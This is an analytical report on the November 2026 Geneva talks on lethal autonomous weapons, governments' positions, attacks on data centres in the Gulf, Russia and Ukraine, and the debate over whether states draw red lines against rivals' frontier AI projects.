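In November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Early on 21 November they agreed to continue talks until 2028, but did not decide whether the result will be binding.

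In the cases so far, it was hard to tell whether a government acted because of AI. The Geneva talks were about autonomy, so the wording each government accepted or refused is fairly direct evidence of what it would restrict.

### A veto for every party

The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so any country can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The convention is a general treaty with five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, and supporters of a new treaty wanted a sixth. The Guardian reported that the CCW had passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's summary in *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). However, the parties agreed rules in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions.

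The number of states that wanted a treaty depends on how support is measured. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly, compared with 156 for the 2025 resolution (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Such resolutions are not binding, so a yes vote commits a state to little. By August 2026, 130 countries had expressed support for a binding agreement in some forum, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 that supported a binding protocol or were open to one. More than 70 states, including 66 of the convention's parties (just over half), had said they were ready to negotiate from a text that government experts were drafting.

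### The experts' draft

The expert group was open to every party and met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Its task was to write the "elements of an instrument", meaning the content of possible rules, without deciding whether they would be legally binding.

The working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's characteristics beforehand.

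The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Earlier that day its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood the definition. According to a United Nations transcript, he said it depends on what a system is capable of doing, whatever its designers intended. He also said that a weapon sent against a group of targets can fall outside the definition if soldiers have picked out one particular formation, but falls inside it if they give the weapon a category of target and it decides which members to attack.

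That reading settles some questions that the Pentagon's phrase "specific target group" leaves open. Israel's radar-hunting Harpy would be an autonomous weapon, and so would a Hornet programmed to find a common type of Russian van, if the reports about it are right. A Bumblebee that needs a pilot to designate each target would not be. Drones like the Altius are harder to classify, because their software may be able to do more than their operators allow. Under a test of capability, such a drone would still count as an autonomous weapon even if its operators had a standing order to ask a person first. It is less clear whether it would count if the manufacturer had switched the function off.

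The definition survived the last week of talks better than the rules did:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons with unpredictable effects | Ban on use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects | No such ban |
| Making or transferring weapons that no one could use lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Nothing, because the chair removed the paragraph |
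| Software that changes its own mission | States should prevent significant changes without human intervention | No requirement for human approval |
| Legal review after a major modification | States should carry one out | Nothing |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |

In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, the chair said he had removed the paragraph on manufacture because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. Other cuts came later, and the next week Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly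 watered down".

The remaining text mostly restated existing law. Turkey still put on record that "must" referred only to duties each state already had, and that human control did not mean constant direct control. The great powers all accepted that people must exercise judgement over these weapons, but the document creates no new obligations.

### The final night

According to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026), the conference began on 16 November with a dispute over the rights of observers, and Russia blocked the agenda. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

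*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened to that proposal. It appeared in a newsletter from Lex International, a group that campaigns for stronger international law. Løvold clearly wanted a treaty, and some of the account relies on what delegates said in the corridors. The Guardian also attributed the collapse to Russian objections.

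| Time | Wording on the table | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Starting point, with majority support |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | The United States and Russia, by Løvold's account, which does not say who proposed which phrase |
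| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | Unclear; nobody seemed to know what the term meant |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, then one with binding and non-binding "elements" | Treaty supporters, as concessions to Russia and the United States |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Treaty supporters, as a further concession |
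| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions | Russia, which reportedly objected to both |

Treaty supporters had given up the guarantee of binding rules by two in the morning, but Russia still would not agree to negotiate, even though the text might turn out to be voluntary. It also refused to say in advance that the text would prohibit anything. The conference ended just before five.

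A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced one. But the Geneva mandate refers only to "an instrument", so any party can spend the next two years arguing about what kind of instrument that means.

The result is still slightly stronger than the previous mandate, which asked experts only for elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it more pessimistically. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that negotiators thought it better than nothing.

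### What each government wanted, and why

Russia gave its reasons at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). It argued that existing law already applies to weapons that use AI, that nobody had made a convincing case for further limits, and that the weapons could reduce the harm war does. It accepted human control but wanted each state to decide how to exercise it. It also opposed moving the talks to any other forum, where it would have lost its veto. In November the head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. A treaty might also restrict drones that Russia has already deployed.

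In September the United States praised the definition and the text on human judgement, then listed questions the experts had not settled, such as when an army should review a weapon it has modified. It wanted a multi-year mandate, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In November it proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, The Science Diplomat reported. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which also summarises the Guardian's reporting, Washington largely prefers to let each state set its own controls in line with the laws of war.

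The Pentagon had its own working group on autonomous weapons, and an internal memo of 30 November, reported by DefenseScoop, set 1 October 2027 as the target date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the Pentagon's drone programmes together. Under the American proposal, the Geneva talks would have run until about 2031, four years after the command's target date. The United States could have sincere technical reasons for wanting more time and still benefit from the delay.

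Israel also opposed a timetable for a binding agreement. In September its delegate stressed that the experts' report left open what form any rules would take, and said Israel was ready to continue the discussion.

China was more favourable to new rules, though cautious. It told the September meeting that it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and hoped the parties would agree on a mandate by consensus. It did not ask for a binding treaty there, and requiring consensus would let any state, including China, veto the result.

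Ukraine did not speak at that session. It has promised human control in general terms, but it is unclear whether it would accept a binding limit on drones it depends on, particularly if Russia stayed outside the agreement.

Britain, France and Germany disagreed about how soon to negotiate. France told the September meeting that it would accept a negotiating mandate, but that experts still had to work on issues such as testing and software that alters its own mission. Germany wanted to keep working towards a "meaningful instrument". On 22 October France and Germany joined 50 states in a group led by Ireland that proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Britain did not join. It had also stayed out of a similar statement in September 2025, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. In September 2026 its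 delegate argued for preserving the experts' consensus, which in practice meant a mandate that Russia and the United States could accept.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the one-year negotiation. Their main argument was speed. Austria added that without common rules, countries would interpret the law differently and weaken it. New Zealand expected a treaty to improve compliance by giving all states the same obligations. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The experts' report does not contain one.

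Russia's veto makes other states' positions harder to judge. Turkey said in September that the group's work should not become a step towards binding rules, and India wanted further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. Once Russia had refused, Turkey, India and China did not have to say how far they would have gone. The conference is therefore strong evidence of Russia's position, good evidence of the United States' position, and weak evidence of the positions of states that could stay quiet.

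### A way around the veto

Treaty supporters have another option, which Panama mentioned in September. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General must then ask all the parties for their views. If a majority agrees (at least 65 of the 128), a negotiating conference goes ahead and any country may attend. Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties that had already said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text.

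A margin of one is thin, and some of the 66 may have meant only that they would negotiate alongside the major military powers. Singapore, which has not ruled out a treaty, argued in September that a binding agreement would hardly be effective without the states that have the most advanced weapons. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is evidence for both sides. Its supporters wrote it outside the CCW and most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did.

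A treaty joined by its supporters alone would restrict only their own armies. Proposing a treaty is diplomatic action, step two on the response scale. No state that wanted binding rules is known to have threatened Russia or the United States with a penalty for refusing them.

### Whether the draft covers software that suggests targets

The draft does not cover the systems that drew the most criticism in Gaza, because its definition is limited to weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Lavender reportedly rated people, but an officer approved each name and others carried out the strike. The draft does not say how careful the human intervention must be, so a 20-second check that the target was male would apparently be enough to exclude a system.

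The answer would change if an army connected such software directly to armed drones and removed the approval step. The software and drones together would then be what the December draft calls a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology. CSIS's proposed change to the Pentagon's definition would cover such software even with the approval step in place.

One paragraph in the December draft calls on states to prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, which is the problem that officers described in Gaza. But the paragraph applies only to autonomous weapons, where a person has less opportunity to accept or reject individual suggestions.

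Stop Killer Robots also separates the two subjects, listing the use of AI in Gaza and by American forces in Iran under military AI "more broadly". SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warned that states might be missing a chance to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with those on other military AI. Even the one-year treaty that Austria and its partners wanted would not have covered Lavender if it had kept this definition. Israel's opposition to a timetable is therefore easier to explain by weapons like the Harpy, which a treaty could have restricted.

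## Why no rival tried to stop these systems

Across the seven cases, only the American controls on chips that can train frontier models clearly meet the definition of a deterrent response. The table gives the strongest known response by a state in each case. The V2U case has two rows because Washington treats the drone's chips and training chips differently.

| Case | Strongest known response | Step | Was AI the reason? |
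|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's AI-guided drones | Russia bombed arms plants, as it had since 2022 | 4 | No sign of it |
| Russia's V2U | Western governments banned exports of its electronics to Russia | 3 | No, the bans came first |
| Chips for training frontier models | The United States limited sales to China | 3 | Yes |
| Drone strike on Russia's bombers | Russia threatened to respond and asked Washington and London to restrain Kyiv | 2 | No |
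| Israel's targeting software | The United States, Britain and Germany held back some arms | 3 | No |
| Commercial AI in war | The United States penalised Anthropic for limiting military use | Outside the scale | No rival was involved |
| Ukraine's combat data | None known | None | Does not apply |
| Geneva talks | Treaty supporters proposed binding rules | 2 | Yes |

Five explanations could account for this pattern:

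1. States respond only to AI that could give a rival strategic dominance.
2. States draw lines around targets and effects, whatever technology the attacker uses.
3. The great powers want these weapons themselves.
4. Nobody could stop cheap, widely available software at an acceptable cost.
5. No state has a working red line on AI yet.

### How the explanations fare

The dominance explanation fits the chip controls best, since they cover the chips that train frontier models but not the module that steers a V2U drone. Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China counts against the explanation. Most of the other cases barely test it. A drone with a three-kilogram warhead doesn't give any state dominance, so rivals would not have tried to stop it whether or not they had a red line for more powerful systems.

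The strike on Russia's bombers is the best evidence that states draw red lines according to targets and effects. Russia's complaints and its nuclear doctrine both concerned the sites attacked, not AI. Gaza fits this pattern too, since Britain acted over a risk of unlawful conduct and the United States over heavy bombs in a crowded city. The chip controls do not fit, because they restrict chips by performance, before anyone has used them to cause harm. The Geneva talks do not fit either, because a majority of governments there wanted rules on a technology itself.

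The strongest evidence that the great powers want these weapons comes from Geneva, where Russia refused even to negotiate while the Pentagon was setting up a command for autonomous warfare. Wanting autonomous weapons explains why a government would block a treaty, but not why it would leave a rival's weapons alone. A state can want a weapon and still try to keep it from others, as the nuclear powers have done for decades. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that for most countries merely building a nuclear weapon crosses a line. China could likewise have refused to supply Russia with parts for the V2U and still kept its own drones.

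The difficulty of stopping the software explains the V2U case well, since export bans have not kept its cheap modules out of Russia. It does not explain Gaza well, because Israel depended on American bombs and Washington could have attached conditions to them. It also has little bearing on frontier AI, which needs large buildings full of scarce chips.

The explanation that no working red line existed fits nearly every row of the table, but this supports it only weakly, because it would fit almost any inaction. The American discussion of export rules for Nvidia's Jetson modules is better evidence. It became public only after three people had died at a petrol station, which suggests that officials were working out a line after the event. The chip controls are evidence that a line did exist, unless a limit that Washington relaxes for money is not a working one.

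Several of these explanations can be true at once. China may have tolerated the V2U because it wanted good relations with Moscow, expected Russia to find other parts, and saw no threat to itself.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Two of the five explanations, that states want these weapons and that the weapons are hard to stop, give a state reasons not to act wherever it draws its red line. The other three concern the red line itself and are hard to distinguish by a state's inaction.

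Suppose each of the three explanations starts with a probability of one in three. Suppose also that a rival would leave a given battlefield system alone with probability 0.95 if red lines lie at strategic dominance, 0.95 if they follow targets and effects, and 0.99 if no line exists. These numbers are invented, but the pattern would be similar for any set of high probabilities. If a rival does leave the system alone, we can update each explanation with Bayes' rule. Multiplying one third by each of the three probabilities gives 0.317, 0.317 and 0.330, and dividing these by their sum, 0.963, gives new probabilities of about 33, 33 and 34 percent.

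| Where the line lies | Before | After one case with no response | After seven such cases | After one clear response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At strategic dominance | 33% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Around targets and effects | 33% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Nowhere yet | 33% | 34% | 40% | 9% |

Seven cases of silence shift the odds more than one does, but the calculation wrongly treats them as independent. The same few governments appear repeatedly, with the same interests. A realistic probability for the "nowhere yet" explanation would be between 34 and 40 percent. A single clear response would shift the odds much more, cutting that probability from 33 percent to 9, but it would not distinguish between the other two explanations unless people also knew what had provoked it.

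A better test would be an event for which the explanations predict different responses. Suppose a rival came to believe that a laboratory was close to an intelligence recursion, with AI designing its own successors. If states draw red lines at dominance, the chance that the rival would respond with a threat or sabotage might be 50 percent. If they draw them according to targets and effects, it might be 5 percent, because the laboratory would not yet have hurt anyone. If they have no red lines, it might be 1 percent. A response would then raise the probability of the dominance explanation from 33 percent to 89 percent, and inaction would lower it to 20 percent.

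Secrecy weakens even this test. If half of all responses stayed secret, the absence of a known response would leave the probability of the dominance explanation at 28 percent instead of 20.

### Attacks on data centres

There is no public evidence that any state has sabotaged the training of a frontier model. This is only weak evidence that none has, because a saboteur would want the damage to look like an ordinary failure. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis asked why there were no visible threats or sabotage beyond export controls, but he left the question for later research.

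States have, however, started to attack data centres. On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit Gulf sites run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services. According to Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026), this disrupted banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps for more than 24 hours. Amazon said drones had "directly struck" two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain by landing nearby, Fortune (2026) reported.

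Iran's stated purpose was military. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, quotes the Iranian news agency Fars as saying that Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres helped its enemy's armed forces and spies. Heise's *Iran*, a report from the German technology news site, cautions that nobody can verify this and that Iran might have been justifying an accidental hit. The doubt is greatest for the Bahrain site, because Amazon described a near miss there. Intent became more plausible when Iran hit an Amazon facility in Bahrain again on 1 April and the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, gave the same reason, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026).

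Kahn reported that the American military was running Claude on Amazon's cloud for some intelligence work, and several news organisations had said that the military used the model to help identify targets in Iran. An attack meant to stop that would have been a deterrent response in the full sense. But the Fars statement Kahn quotes doesn't mention AI, and outsiders don't know whether the drones interrupted any military computing. *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) describes the sites as non-AI data centres.

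Iran did threaten a frontier AI project by name. On 3 April a Revolutionary Guards general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, published a video with satellite pictures of the Stargate campus that OpenAI plans to use in Abu Dhabi. He said Iran would strike it if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power plants. Iran threatened the expensive campus to protect its electricity supply, and did not ask OpenAI to stop building.

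A threat on 30 November followed the same logic. Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran would also attack AI data centres if the United States resumed its strikes. He predicted that the American capital market would collapse, and *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that he promised the "greatest economic crisis of the century". Iran did single out AI as a target, but because of the money invested in it.

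The best candidate for an attack aimed at AI itself came from the other side. On 6 April an American-Israeli strike damaged a data centre at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran that supports Iran's AI platform and other digital services. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reports that the strike also hit laboratories and a mosque, and that Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure inside universities. University officials said the attackers were aiming at AI research, according to CW Pakistan's *Iran University Claims US Israel Attack Targeted AI Research And Scientific Progress* (2026). If they were right, the strike was step four on the response scale, with AI as the reason. But only the Iranian side has made this claim, and attacks in the war also hit other universities, so the strike can be explained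 without AI as the motive.

Retaliation led Russia and Ukraine to attack each other's data centres. From late September 2026 Russia damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight companies in Ukraine, and its defence ministry called this a "forced digital detox", according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex, and Zelensky said of that attack, "We hit back." Ukrainian drones then hit a data centre that Sberbank was building.

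The attacks damaged Russian AI whether or not Ukraine intended that. Yandex kept its three supercomputers in the buildings the drones hit, and they ran on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace (Council on Foreign Relations, *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*). The sites made up about 11 percent of the country's data-centre capacity, and full repairs could take six months (The Moscow Times, *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes*, 2026). But a Kremlin-aligned university estimated that Russian AI was three to five years behind the leaders, so Ukraine was not rushing to prevent a Russian superintelligence.

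Governments justified these attacks and threats by citing military support, retaliation and economic damage. None said it wanted to stop a rival's model from becoming too capable. This favours the view that states draw red lines based on targets and effects, and unlike the silence over drones, it is evidence from things governments did. The evidence is limited because governments at war choose their public reasons carefully. We can also infer little from it about Washington and Beijing, which are not at war with each other.

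The attacks support MAIM's premise that data centres are easy to hit, but they offer less evidence that hitting one achieves much. In September Amazon gave up on restoring data kept only at two of the Gulf sites, but said that most customers had recovered by moving to other regions. Yandex restored access to about 97 percent of the affected customer data. A strike may set back a country that cannot buy new chips by years, but it would probably set back a company with data centres on several continents by months.

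### The dispute over MAIM's red lines

Critics of MAIM had argued since 2025 that it would not produce a usable red line. Their objections are relevant to whether states lack one because the subject is new or because AI makes red lines hard to draw.

Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI research with a nuclear launch, which is a single, unmistakable event that satellites can see. A state can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. A rival may not see the steps, or may misjudge what a model can do. An attack could also provoke a worse reply, since American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

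They also argued that governments regard training a model as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. The attacks of 2026 have made the second claim outdated. At least three governments have now bombed data centres, but nobody has yet treated an ordinary training run as an act of war.

Three of Abecassis's seven conditions for deterrence concern the red line. A state must not be able to do what the line forbids without crossing it, its rival must be able to monitor the line, and both must understand where it is. He thinks a line at the intelligence recursion fails because it leaves rivals to react at the last possible moment. An earlier line is hard to draw because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, so nobody can forbid one and allow the other. Developers also cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and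 they can make a model more capable after training by giving it better tools.

He also finds the proposal for inspections circular. States are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they would not know when the threat should apply. He would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. American chip controls already use a threshold of that kind.

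In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, raised a problem that would remain even if the red line were perfect. In a passage quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, they say that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having a rival destroy it. Suppose the project costs *C*, success is worth *V*, and sabotage succeeds with probability *s*. A state that weighs only these things goes ahead if (1 − *s*)*V* is greater than *C*. If success is worth ten times the cost, the threat deters only when sabotage works more than 90 percent of the time, and if it is worth a hundred times the cost, more than 99 percent. Abecassis expects sabotage mostly to delay a project, so he concludes that the threat would have to include wider attacks, which are far more dangerous.

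Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the theory does have a line, because a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help would clearly warrant disruption. They expect this process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear reply without saying how devastating, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce vague words such as "reasonable". But Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat tied to "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person) would be too vague to shape anyone's behaviour. They argue that a rival that raced ahead anyway would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down.

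As with the silence over drones, the power-grid example doesn't show why rivals held back. They may have left the grid alone because they feared a nuclear reply, feared an ordinary war, or had no reason to attack it that year. The example does show that a threat can work, or at least survive, without spelling out exactly what would trigger it. But American officials had made that threat in public. No government is known to have made even a vague threat about a recursion, and leaving the position of a line unclear is of little use if nobody has said the line exists.

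A better defense of MAIM, made in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that stealing a rival's model is arguably a maiming attack because it narrows the lead that makes the rival dangerous. If so, states could already be responding to one another's frontier projects through espionage, and outsiders would see almost nothing.

Some analysts want to deter attacks by making them pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to keep operating through an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which asks states not to harden their projects in ways that a rival could read as a bid for dominance. The Gulf attacks have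 made this conflict practical. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, suggested that data centres there might need missile defence. Defences against Iranian drones would look much the same to Beijing as defences meant to protect a superintelligence project.

### Limits that nobody writes down

States can also arrive at a limit without announcing or negotiating it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies who barely communicate can still keep a war within bounds by settling on limits that stand out to both sides, such as a river or the complete avoidance of a weapon. Armies kept poison gas off the battlefield for most of the Second World War partly because "no gas" was a simple rule. Allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, which neither side could have settled by example.

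Autonomy is a poor candidate for such a limit. From the ground, a drone following a truck its operator marked looks the same as one that picked the truck itself. The definition proposed in Geneva depends on what a weapon can do, which an enemy usually learns only from wreckage. This helps explain why campaigners want a written treaty, in which negotiators can define degrees of autonomy that soldiers could never signal to each other.

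Attacks on the submarines and mobile missiles that guarantee nuclear retaliation would be a more visible limit, as would attacks on data centres inside the United States or China. No state is known to have bombed a data centre in either country. But fear of war with a nuclear power would be enough to deter such an attack even if the building held only banking records, so the lack of attacks does not show that either government has a red line about AI.

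Military practice can also remove a limit. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that armies shape the rules on autonomous weapons by building and using them, often long before diplomats agree on any. One of their examples is air defence, where operators have for decades supervised systems that track and engage targets faster than a person could. Each such system made a smaller human role seem normal without any government having to declare a new standard.

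Ukraine and Russia may be doing the same with drones. Ukraine reportedly launches thousands of AI-guided Hornets, and Russian state media boast about drones that choose targets. Turkey's loose interpretation of human control at Geneva would allow most of these weapons. On this account, the lack of a deterrent response matters more than the probability example suggests, because each use that goes unanswered makes the next objection harder to sustain, whatever rivals' reasons for not responding.

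States sometimes ban weapons they have grown used to. Armies used anti-personnel mines for most of the twentieth century before a majority of states banned them. Whether states come to accept a practice may depend on how quickly it spreads, and attacks on data centres spread fast. Kahn described the strikes of March 2026 as probably the first deliberate air attacks on such sites in any conflict. By October, Russia and Ukraine were bombing each other's data centres.
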